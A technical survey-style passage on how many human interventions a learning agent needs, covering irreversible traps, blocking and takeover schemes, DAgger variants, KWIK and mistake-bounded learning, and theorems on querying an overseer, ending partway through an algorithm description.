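# How many human interventions a learning agent needs

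## What counts as an intervention, and why some learners need them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the rewards its actions bring. Failed attempts are harmless in a video game, but on a road or in an operating theatre they can do irreversible harm. Researchers and companies therefore often have a person watch the program, veto its actions, take the controls or answer its questions. Because that person's time is expensive, researchers study how much of it a program needs before it can act alone, and what affects that amount.

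The learner is the program in training. The overseer is the human who helps it, or sometimes a second program standing in for a human. Papers also call the overseer a mentor, advisor, expert or supervisor. An intervention is any single act of help.

### States, rewards and regret

At each step the learner observes a state, such as the position of a robot arm or the picture on a game screen, and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores what happened. The learner's rule for turning states into actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Early in training, the learner mostly tries actions without knowing what they do. In a small grid world that David Abel describes in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner starts in a corner without knowing that its arrow symbols stand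 for directions. It tries the left arrow, runs into a wall, and learns only that this action left it where it was.

Many studies divide learning into episodes. The learner acts for a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, and then a reset returns it to a starting state whether or not it has crashed. Other studies follow one continuous run of T steps with no reset. Because a reset automatically undoes any crash, results from the episodic setting do not necessarily hold in the continuous one.

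The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret, which is the expected reward of a reference policy over the horizon minus the learner's expected reward. The reference policy varies between papers. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) compares the learner with the best possible policy, while *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the overseer, who may be far from perfect. Either way, theorists want regret to be sublinear, which means it grows more slowly than the horizon. If regret grows as the square root of the horizon, for instance, the learner loses 100 units of reward over 10,000 steps and 1,000 over a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

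### Heaven or Hell

Trial and error cannot guarantee sublinear regret when errors are permanent. Marcus Hutter gave the standard demonstration in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Consider two environments with the same two actions, A and B. In the first, a learner that opens with A receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and a learner that opens with B receives 0 forever. In the second, A and B are swapped. The learner cannot tell the two environments apart before its first move. Over T steps, opening with A loses nothing in the first environment and T units of reward in the second, while opening with B does the reverse. Choosing by coin toss loses T/2 on average in both. The expected regrets in the two environments always add up to T, so in at least one of them the learner's expected regret is at least T/2, however long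 it runs.

A learner that avoids or delays trying unknown actions can still have high regret. Suppose it has a familiar action worth 0.5 a step and one untried action that leads to 1 a step forever in a kind environment and 0 a step forever in a harsh one. If it never tries the unknown action, it forgoes T/2 over T steps in the kind environment. If it waits until step t to try it, it forgoes t/2 in the kind environment and loses (T − t)/2 in the harsh one, which sum to T/2 for every t. An overseer who knows which environment the learner is in can bring regret to zero in both cases by answering one query at the start.

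Researchers disagree about how much of the loss after a fatal first move should count against the learner, which is a matter of definition. Hutter thought it fairer to count the move as a single wrong decision, since the learner had no information with which to make a better one. By that measure, a learner in Hell performs perfectly from the second step onwards, because nothing it does there matters. Plaut and colleagues reject such measures for high-stakes uses, because a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Their objection seems right for deciding whether to allow the car on the road, though Hutter's measure is still a reasonable way to judge the learner's reasoning.

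Kosoy uses "trap" to mean a state that permanently destroys value, and points out that algorithms with good guarantees in the episodic setting tend to enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop exploring. Simulations in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) show this on a small scale. Three exploring agents moved around a grid of walls, rewards and traps until they fell into the traps. A fourth agent left exploration to a mentor. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. The fourth agent avoided the traps and eventually outperformed both the mentor and the three explorers.

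A designer can avoid the problem in several ways, each with a drawback. The designer can assume that every error is recoverable, which is true in games but not in surgery. The designer can write the safety rules into the learner beforehand, but Kosoy observes that human knowledge of a task is often too complex and intuitive to formalise. The designer can also train the learner in a simulator, where accidents do no harm, but this works only if the simulator captures whatever causes them.

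A learner might also decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the overseer, whose help can be expensive or impractical at scale, and lets the learner abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. Regret is then sublinear if the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. But the bound worsens exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and no algorithm succeeds if every input is far from familiar ones. Abstaining must also be harmless, which it is not for a car in moving traffic. In these cases, the remaining option is outside help, which Plaut and colleagues proved can be enough even when errors are permanent.

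### Blocks, takeovers and answers

Help comes in three main forms. One is the block, in which the overseer rejects the learner's proposed action before it takes effect, usually replacing it with a safe one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee Atari games this way, frame by frame, then trained a classifier, the blocker, to take over. Their overseer blocked only catastrophes, which they define as actions the human finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian would be a catastrophe, but driving too slowly for a while would not.

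In a takeover, the overseer controls the system directly for a time. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human driver could take control of a test vehicle by turning the steering wheel and give it back by pressing a button.

A query is a request by the learner for the overseer's action in the current situation. In Kosoy's scheme, the overseer's action goes straight to the environment in place of the learner's. In some training schemes, it only enters a dataset, and the learner may already have done something else. If so, the answer can still teach the learner, but it comes too late to prevent harm from what the learner did. This difference is easy to miss when papers on both kinds of scheme report "queries".

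*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes taking control, which prevents harm, from a corrective action, which supplies a target for learning, and from an approval, which authorises a change to the system. One takeover may both prevent harm and supply a learning target, or do only one of these. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot washing a cup. When the cup slips, the operator may catch it, reposition it or finish the wash. Pulling the arm away protects the cup but teaches the robot nothing about washing.

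Schemes also differ in who decides when help happens. In human-gated schemes the overseer decides, and so must watch continuously and recognize trouble quickly. Kelly and colleagues concede that their method does not suit domains where the expert cannot react in time. In learner-gated schemes (roboticists say "robot-gated") the learner decides, and the overseer can do other work between requests. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) requests a takeover when several copies of the policy disagree about what to do, which suggests a novel state, or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. The weakness of this method is that the learner requests no help if both signals miss a danger.

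### Learning from the overseer's actions

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to turn an overseer's skill into a policy. The overseer performs the task, a recording pairs each state with the action chosen there, and the learner fits a policy that reproduces those actions. All the human work comes before the learner acts. Once the learner acts, a small error can carry it into a state that the recordings don't cover, where another error is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε on the overseer's states can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps of its own. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is ten errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

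Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. After a first round of demonstrations, the learner acts, and the overseer labels each state it reaches with the action the overseer would have chosen. The learner retrains on all the data gathered so far, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost then grows as uTε, plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on states that the learner itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the overseer takes over afterwards. If the overseer can recover within a few steps, u is small and the gain over behaviour cloning is large. In Heaven or Hell, one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, so u is as large as T and the guaranteed advantage disappears. Gathering the data also means putting a half-trained learner in control, and Kelly and colleagues add that people label poorly when their own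 steering has no effect on the vehicle.

### Five ways to count the same hour

Suppose a robot takes one action per second for an hour while a person sits beside it. The person takes over twice, for thirty seconds each time. The robot never asks for anything, and its training data include only the states in which the person had control.

| Unit | What it counts | Total for the hour |
|---|---|---|
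| Queries | Requests made by the learner | 0 |
| Takeovers | Times the overseer seizes control | 2 |
| Steps under human control | Actions chosen by the overseer | 60 |
| Labelled states | States stored with the overseer's action | 60 |
| Minutes of watching | Time the overseer must pay attention | 60 |

This robot looks almost independent if we count takeovers, but it has saved nobody any time. If the person had labelled every state, as in the basic form of DAgger, the same hour would have produced 3,600 labels and no takeovers. Real sessions show similar gaps between the number of interventions and the time a person spends. For the game of Pong, Saunders and colleagues needed only 120 labelled catastrophes, but the learner attempted one only once every 166 observations, so the person had to get through about 20,000 observations at 0.8 seconds each, which took around four hours.

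Each takeover takes time beyond the person's actions at the controls, because they must first drop other work, reach the controls and understand the situation. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses L for the time that one switch of control takes, measured in robot steps. Counting the switches in and out, ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20 steps, while two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. If L is 30, the totals are 620 and 140 steps, although the person performs twenty actions in both cases.

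Counting human actions instead of interventions can reverse the ranking of two methods. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger made 0.88 interventions per episode during training, and an older method, SafeDAgger, made 3.89. But the human performed 43.6 actions per episode under ThriftyDAgger and 19.8 under SafeDAgger. On these figures, ThriftyDAgger takes less of the human's time only if switching in and out for each intervention takes more than about eight robot steps in total. Hoque and colleagues averaged over successful episodes alone, so the figures for both methods exclude help given during failed attempts.

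Mathematical papers mostly count queries, which leaves out the cost of keeping an overseer on call. Experiments in which a human can take over often report the number of interventions, but *Physical AI* points out that fewer interventions do not indicate improvement if failures increase, so a count of help means little without the failure rate.

### What drives the amount

The number of interventions a learner needs depends partly on the size of its hypothesis class, the set of environments or policies it treats as possible. Heaven or Hell has two hypotheses, and one answer separates them. Hutter gives a larger case in which exactly one of N outputs is correct and the others earn nothing. A learner on its own may make N − 1 wrong attempts before it finds the correct output, but an overseer who knows it could identify it in one answer. More hypotheses therefore mean more to learn, but the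 number of queries need not grow in proportion.

Overseers also make mistakes. Kosoy's guarantee requires an overseer who never enters a trap and who has at least some minimum chance of picking the best action. Plaut and colleagues allow a worse overseer, but they set a lower standard, since their learner only has to match the overseer. Real people are inconsistent overseers. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. About 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps were human interventions. Participants tended to step in when progress had stalled, rather than in response to a single bad action, and their corrections were often worse than what the fully trained policy would have done in the same states. This pilot study measured poor corrections, but not how often people let a catastrophic action through. That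 kind of error, a false negative, matters most when harm is permanent.

The last factor is how dangerous the environment is, which depends on whether an error can be undone, how often the learner comes near one, and how much warning the overseer gets. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. Losing a point at Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames before the ball is lost, and an overseer would need skill at the game to veto it. They also slowed the games down so that a person could keep up, but real traffic cannot be slowed in this way.

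## How the number of hypotheses affects the number of queries

In Hutter's example of N possible outputs, one answer was enough because the overseer could name the correct output. An overseer usually says only what to do in the current situation, which rules out just the candidates that would have acted differently. The number of queries therefore depends on how many candidates each answer removes and on whether the learner may guess in the meantime.

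### Ten mistakes or 1,023 queries

Suppose a robot must learn the heaviest load its arm can lift without breaking. It has N = 1,024 candidate policies, exactly one of which is correct. Policy 1 lifts loads of up to 1 kilogram and refuses anything heavier, policy 2 lifts up to 2 kilograms, and so on. Loads arrive one at a time, in an order the robot doesn't control.

If wrong decisions do no lasting harm, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates and then find out whether the majority was right. Each time it was wrong, the learner can rule out at least half of the candidates. With N candidates, the learner therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or ten if N is 1,024. Theorists call this method the halving algorithm and still use it as a building block. For example, *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies it to a class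 of 2^r functions to bound the number of mistakes by r.

If one wrong lift destroys the arm, the learner must avoid even the first of those ten mistakes. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined the KWIK framework for this case. The learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know", after which it receives the correct answer. The paper's enumeration algorithm answers only when all remaining candidates agree. Each "I don't know" removes at least one candidate, so the learner needs at most N − 1 queries, which is 1,023 for the robot.

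The robot needs all 1,023 queries if its arm can lift 1,024 kilograms and the loads arrive from lightest to heaviest. All the candidates would lift 1 kilogram. At 2 kilograms only policy 1 refuses, so the learner asks, is told the load is safe, and removes policy 1. At 3 kilograms it removes policy 2, and so on up to the heaviest load. If the first load had weighed 513 kilograms and each later one had split the remaining candidates in half, ten queries would have been enough. Li and colleagues assume the worst order because a learner's own behaviour can affect which situations it meets next, so it cannot rely on a favourable order.

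The gap can be even wider. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) considers a class in which each candidate singles out one input and treats all the others alike. If exactly one of 1,024 situations is dangerous, a learner that treats every situation as safe makes only one mistake, but that mistake is catastrophic. A learner that must avoid it may need 1,023 queries, because each reply of "safe" clears only one situation.

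A finite class needs at most N − 1 queries, and a class with helpful structure can need far fewer. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them, and the learner must predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 patrons there are 1,048,576 possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 379 queries. They also describe an infinite class that needs only three queries, in which the learner must predict the distance from any point on a plane to an unknown target. Three distances are enough because, when measured from points that are not on one line, they fix the target's position.

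### Trading mistakes for queries

A learner that is allowed a few mistakes needs far fewer queries. Sayedi and colleagues start with a learner that may make one mistake. Given 1,024 candidates, it counts the candidates whose predictions are in the minority on each new input. If there are fewer than 32, the square root of 1,024, it follows the majority, and otherwise it asks. Each query removes at least 32 candidates, so the learner can ask at most 32 times before its first mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 candidates, and from then on the learner asks whenever the remaining candidates disagree. In general, a learner that starts with N candidates and may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) queries.

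The paper compares this result to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg must test each floor in order from the bottom, but someone with two can use the first to test widely spaced floors and go floor by floor only after it breaks. Similarly, a learner that can survive one mistake can skip most of the questions.

This formula is only an upper bound. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the exact optimum for deterministic learners. For threshold rules like the robot's load limits, the worst-case total of mistakes and queries is the largest t for which 1 + t + C(t,2) + … + C(t,k+1) is at most N, where C(t,j) is the number of ways to choose j items from t. With one mistake allowed (k = 1) and N = 1,024, the sum is 991 at t = 44 and 1,036 at t = 45, so the total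 is 44.

| Mistakes the learner may make | Upper bound on queries (Sayedi and colleagues) | Exact worst-case total of mistakes and queries (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first mistake brings most of the saving. A learner whose first mistake would be fatal gets none of it.

Often only one kind of mistake is fatal, and a needless refusal does little harm. When another algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues is applied to danger, the only mistakes it makes are needless refusals. Suppose there are ten possible warning signs, and a situation is dangerous if it shows at least one sign from some unknown subset. There are again 1,024 candidates, one for each subset. The learner refuses if it sees a sign it knows to be dangerous, or at least two signs whose meaning it doesn't know. Otherwise, if it sees one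 unknown sign, it asks. It makes at most five mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it asks at most 10 − 2M times. But the guarantee assumes that the learner finds out after every refusal whether the situation was dangerous. If only the overseer can tell, the overseer has to review every refusal, and the query count doesn't include those reviews.

Halving also assumes that each candidate gives a single right answer. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies hypotheses that permit several answers to the same input. The learner must predict a set that contains the observed answer and includes nothing that the true hypothesis forbids. With N such hypotheses, the learner can be forced to make N − 1 mistakes instead of log₂ N, because observing one permitted answer doesn't show whether another was forbidden. Learners that watch people face a similar difficulty, since seeing a driver brake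 doesn't show whether coasting would also have been acceptable.

A learner also needs more queries when the overseer's answers are random. If an overseer sometimes turns left and sometimes right at the same junction, one answer cannot eliminate a hypothesis that allows both. By Li and colleagues' formula, a learner needs 738 observations to estimate a single unknown probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The three algorithms described next handle randomness by giving each hypothesis a probability and updating it with Bayes' rule.

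### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy combines this kind of updating with permanent traps. The learner starts with N equally probable hypotheses. Each describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the overseer chooses them. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, the learner samples a hypothesis according to its current probabilities and plans to follow the best policy for it.
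2. Before each action, it checks whether the overseer might take that action under every surviving hypothesis. If so, it acts. If the overseer would never take the action under at least one of them, it delegates, and the overseer acts in its place.
3. After each step, it updates the probabilities using the overseer's action, if there was one, and the new state.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If that includes the one it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

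The check in step 2 works because the overseer never enters a trap, so any action the overseer might take is safe. In Heaven or Hell, suppose the learner samples the hypothesis that A is the good action. The overseer would never choose A under the other hypothesis, so the learner delegates. The overseer's choice eliminates one of the two hypotheses, and the learner needs no more help.

The guarantee assumes that states, actions and hypotheses are finite in number, that the learner knows the reward of each state, and that the true hypothesis is on the list. The overseer must also avoid traps and, in every state, choose a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε. If every action is safe, even an overseer who acts at random may meet this standard. A learner that always delegated to that overseer would do no better than chance, whereas Kosoy's learner approaches the best possible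 policy.

Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by measuring the information the learner gains from them. The learner's initial uncertainty about which of the N hypotheses is true is ln N. The learner delegates only when plausible hypotheses disagree about what the overseer might do, so it expects to gain information of at least the order of ηε each time. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of the order of ln N/(ηε), apart from a term for the number of actions. With a fixed threshold, this bound grows only logarithmically with N.

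But η cannot stay fixed. The chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis can be as high as η(N − 1), so a longer list calls for a lower threshold, and the threshold must also fall as the horizon grows. Kosoy measures the horizon with a discount factor γ, which gives a reward n steps away a weight of γ^n, so that roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. Once η is chosen to suit, the probability of more than K delegations is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. One is a failure term, which shrinks as γ approaches 1. The other is 1/K times

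N^1.5 (ln N)^(3/4) (1 − γ)^(−1/4) (1/ε + |A|)^(3/4),

where |A| is the number of actions.

The horizon matters least in this expression. A horizon 10,000 times longer multiplies the delegation scale by only ten, while a list of hypotheses 100 times longer multiplies it by 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the scale by at most 32, and by less if there are many actions. Part of the dependence on N comes from requiring a guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true. If the guarantee only has to hold on average over the N hypotheses, the same calculation gives N^0.5.

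The bound is of little use at realistic horizons. The failure term also contains N^1.5, multiplied by (1 − γ)^(1/4), and with 1,024 hypotheses N^1.5 is 32,768. The bound is informative only when the failure term is below 1, which would require a horizon of more than about 10^18 steps even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1. Kosoy expects that other kinds of bound are possible and proves no matching lower bound, so the algorithm may need far fewer delegations in practice. Plaut and colleagues note that computing the probabilities is intractable without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's finite list.

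### An imitator that acts only on agreement

A learner that only copies the overseer does not have to model the environment. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator designed for a single continuous run. Its hypotheses are policies that the overseer might be following, and there can be infinitely many as long as they can be numbered. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, which the imitator updates whenever the overseer acts.

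At each step, the imitator ranks the policies by their current weight, from highest to lowest. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept policy gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries with the remaining probability. Suppose one of two kept policies brakes with probability 0.7 and coasts with probability 0.3, while the other brakes with probability 0.4 and coasts with probability 0.6. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.4, coasts with probability 0.3 and queries with probability 0.3.

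As long as the overseer's true policy is among those kept, the imitator's own chance of taking an action never exceeds the overseer's. In particular, it never takes an action on its own that the overseer would never take. Theorem 2 puts the probability that the true policy stays among those kept forever at 1 − α/w or more, where w is its prior weight. Theorem 1 limits the queries. If θ_t is the probability of a query at step t, the expected sum of θ_t³ over the whole run is at most

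|A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12).

The designer must set α well below w for Theorem 2 to be useful. If α is a hundredth of w, the chance of ever losing the true policy is at most 1%. The bound in Theorem 1 then grows as the fourth power of 1/w. With N equally weighted policies, the bound grows as N^4, so doubling N multiplies it by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

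An agent can keep querying forever, at a falling rate, even if the sum of its cubed query probabilities is finite. Suppose the query probability at step t is t^(−1/2). The cubes sum to about 2.6 over infinitely many steps, but the expected number of queries is about 2,000 in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million. If the sum of cubes is at most S, then by Hölder's inequality the expected number of queries in T steps is at most T^(2/3) S^(1/3), which is sublinear in T.

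Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a small simulated problem. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients and decides at random whether each restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. The probability for each client and feature is one-third, two-thirds or 1, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 possible policies. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged 487 queries per run, and no client left. All the policies agree on steps that involve no client, which were about five-eighths of the total. The other steps were roughly 12,300 recommendations, and the number of queries was about 4% of that.

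With α at 10^(−14), as in this experiment, and equal prior weights, Theorem 1 limits the sum of cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10^50. This limit cannot be compared directly with the count of 487 queries. Hölder's inequality converts it into a limit on queries, but that limit is lower than the number of steps only after about 2 × 10^50 steps. The theorem therefore does not explain the good result.

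The number of queries probably depends on the structure of the problem. The half-million policies are combinations of 12 probabilities with three possible values each, so every answer about a client tests four of those probabilities and counts against a large share of the policies at once. Cohen and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which one policy departs from the true policy at the first step, another at the second, and so on, so the evidence rules them out one by one, as in the case of the single dangerous situation. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the overseer chooses every action, which would usually raise the weight of the true policy a great deal. This helps less if most of the policies behave alike during that period, and it also takes up the overseer's time.

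### The pessimistic agent

An imitator aims only to match its overseer, but the reinforcement learner described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) can do better. It keeps the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a fraction β, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. To decide whether to query, it samples a model of the world and a model of the overseer, and estimates how much reward the overseer would earn. It hands over control if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

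Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually performs at least as well as the overseer and that its query probability tends to zero, but they give no finite limit on the number of queries. They also prove that, with β close enough to 1, the learner is unlikely ever to be the first to cause any given kind of event, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward from then on. While that model is still among those the learner considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner either does something else or asks the overseer. This protects against disasters that nobody thought to specify, but it also discourages the learner from causing harmless new events. The performance guarantee doesn't count the harm from earlier irreversible errors, so it is one of the measures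 that Plaut and colleagues reject for high-stakes uses.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All these guarantees assume that the true policy or environment is one of the hypotheses (realizability). Suppose the robot's arm is weaker in the cold, but all 1,024 candidate policies depend only on weight. If the robot learns in a warm room, the overseer's answers will be consistent with one of the candidates, and the robot will stop asking after at most 1,023 queries. On the first cold morning, the remaining candidates may all have the robot lift a load that breaks its arm. A falling number of queries is therefore no evidence that the learner is safe. Li and colleagues require the limit on queries to hold even when the truth is not among the hypotheses, although the learner's answers may then be wrong.

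If the overseer's answers contradict every candidate, the enumeration algorithm can conclude that the truth was never on its list. The robot would have to query the overseer in the cold to discover this. Kosoy's learner can go wrong in more ways, because each of its hypotheses also describes the overseer. Even with a perfect model of the environment, it could enter a trap if it wrongly believed that the overseer might take a certain action.

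Allowing for even one exception to a rule can remove the limit on queries. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider a class with a single rule that may be wrong on one unknown input out of infinitely many. A learner that must never make a mistake has to ask about every new input, however many ordinary answers it has received, because any new input could be the exception. They show that randomising the learner's answers does not help. The limit returns if the learner may make at least as many mistakes as there are exceptions. With 1,024 rules, one exception and two permitted mistakes, the total of mistakes and queries is at most 260. This limit does not help when a mistake on the exception would be catastrophic.

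Another option is to use a weaker standard of accuracy. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows the learner's best available model to differ somewhat from the real environment. A model learner that is efficient under this standard still gives an efficient reinforcement learner, but learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. The standard also tolerates small errors everywhere, which may not be acceptable near a trap.

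The designer can instead make the class so broad that it almost certainly contains the truth. Cohen and colleagues suggest including every program that computes a policy, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length. If the shortest program that reproduces the overseer's behaviour is 100 bits long, its weight is around 2^(−100), and the inverse of that weight, raised to the fourth power, is about 10^120. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and a program that reproduced a person's judgement would surely be much longer. Cohen and colleagues also expect any computational model of a person to differ somewhat from the person, and they leave the case of an approximately correct model to future research.

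## How danger and unfamiliar situations affect the number of queries

Kosoy's guarantee requires a finite number of states, but a car's cameras never record exactly the same scene twice. A learner in such a world has to judge whether an earlier answer also applies to a new but similar state. The number of queries depends on how sharply the danger changes between similar states and on how varied the states are.

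### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each step a payoff equal to the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, assuming that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all T steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the overseer's chance of doing so minus the learner's. For example, if the overseer's chance is 0.99 and the learner's is 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

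Small risks add up quickly under this measure. If the loss of 0.001 per step in the earlier example of sublinear regret were a chance of catastrophe, the learner would survive a million steps with probability 0.999^1,000,000, or less than 10^(−434). Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the horizon grows, so a learner facing a longer run must be more cautious from the start.

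The learner never observes the payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody learns that there was no crash, but not how likely one was. In this model, the learner gets feedback only by querying the overseer, whose action then replaces its own, so each query provides protection as well as information. The overseer follows a fixed policy that doesn't have to be the best one. But matching an overseer who is almost certain to cause a catastrophe would not make the learner safe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding any high-stakes application for which no reliably safe overseer exists.

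To use an answer in more than one state, the learner needs some link between states. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Suppose the overseer chose an action in state s′, and the learner now takes the same action in state s. The resulting chance of avoiding catastrophe may differ from what the overseer's own choice in s would give, but by no more than

L × (distance between s and s′),

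where L is a constant that depends on the environment. If L is 1 and the states are 0.01 apart, borrowing the action adds at most one percentage point of risk. On a wide, straight road L would be small. It would be large beside a cliff, where the safe steering angle depends on the car's exact position.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the overseer's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it cannot do so with a sublinear number of queries, even under otherwise favourable conditions.

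### A million steps and a thousand queries

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an environment in which each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses between two actions. They divide the interval into equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which action is safe there. The overseer knows the results. The safe action carries no risk. The risk of the other action is zero at the edges of the section and rises linearly, with slope L, to a peak in the middle. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The learner therefore cannot use an answer from one section to work out which action is safe in another.

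Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner may ask 1,000 times in a million steps. At best, each query falls in a different section, which leaves 9,000 sections unknown. About 90% of the steps fall in those sections, where the learner can only guess, so it chooses the wrong action on about 45% of all steps. Each section is 1/10,000 wide, so the risk of a wrong action is 1/20,000 in the middle of a section and 1/40,000 on average. Over 450,000 wrong steps, these risks add up to 11.25. The learner survives with probability about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, whereas the overseer would certainly have survived.

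The result depends on the number of sections:

| Sections | Steps with the wrong action | Average risk of a wrong step | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25% | 1 in 8,000 | less than 1 in 10 trillion |
| 10,000 | 45% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 77,000 |
| 100,000 | 49.5% | 1 in 400,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 50% | 1 in 4 million | 88% |

If the sections are very narrow, the wrong action is hardly dangerous, but if there are only 1,000, the learner could in principle ask once in each and know the right action in all of them. The proof sets the number of sections at roughly the square root of the product of the number of queries and the number of steps, which always lies between these extremes. As the number of steps grows, the learner can ask in a shrinking share of the sections, while the total risk from guessing rises without limit. For a learner that asks √T times, the chance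 of survival is about 2% over a million steps and about 10^(−54) over a trillion.

The general theorem is that the worst-case regret of any learner with sublinear queries approaches 1, the maximum, even if the learner knows L and sees the whole sequence of states in advance. However, the number of sections in the worst case grows with the length of the run. If it were fixed at 10,000, the learner could eventually ask in every section and then stop asking. The theorem therefore applies only when the overseer's policy can contain any number of unrelated decisions.

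### Measuring the number of unrelated decisions

One measure of this number is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of states for which a class of policies includes every possible combination of two actions. It is 1 for the load-lifting robot in the previous section, because for any single load, one policy lifts it and another refuses it, but no policy lifts the heavier of two loads and refuses the lighter. In the environment with coin tosses, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, because each toss can come out either way.

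The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when the learner sees the right answer after each guess. For the robot with 1,024 possible load limits, it is ten, which is also the most mistakes the halving algorithm can make. If the limit can be any real number, the VC dimension is still 1, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite because the adversary can always pick another load within the range still in doubt.

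Such an adversary needs to control each load exactly, which is rarely realistic. Theorists often assume instead that the states are smooth, meaning that no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution, such as the uniform one. If σ is 1, the states follow the reference distribution. If σ is 0.01 and the reference distribution is uniform, the adversary can confine all the loads to 1% of the range but cannot choose an exact load. With smooth states, a learner can succeed on any class with a finite VC dimension. The positive results of Plaut and colleagues require either a finite Littlestone dimension or both smooth states and a finite VC dimension. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough without smoothness.

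### Asking only in unfamiliar states

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues gave an algorithm that makes both the total regret and the rate of queries approach zero under these conditions. It follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones. Their 2025 paper allows many different learning algorithms to fill the first role. In the version that Plaut and colleagues write out in full, with two possible actions, the learner works as follows:

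1. It keeps a weighted list of policies that the overseer might be following. In each new state, it draws a provisional action, with a probability equal to the combined weight of the policies that choose it.
2. It looks through the stored states in which the overseer chose that same action and finds the nearest one.
3. If even the nearest is further away than a threshold ε, it asks. The overseer's action replaces the provisional one, and the learner stores the state with the answer.
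4. Otherwise, it takes the provisional action.
5. On a random sample of steps, familiar or not, it also asks in order to learn. It then lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

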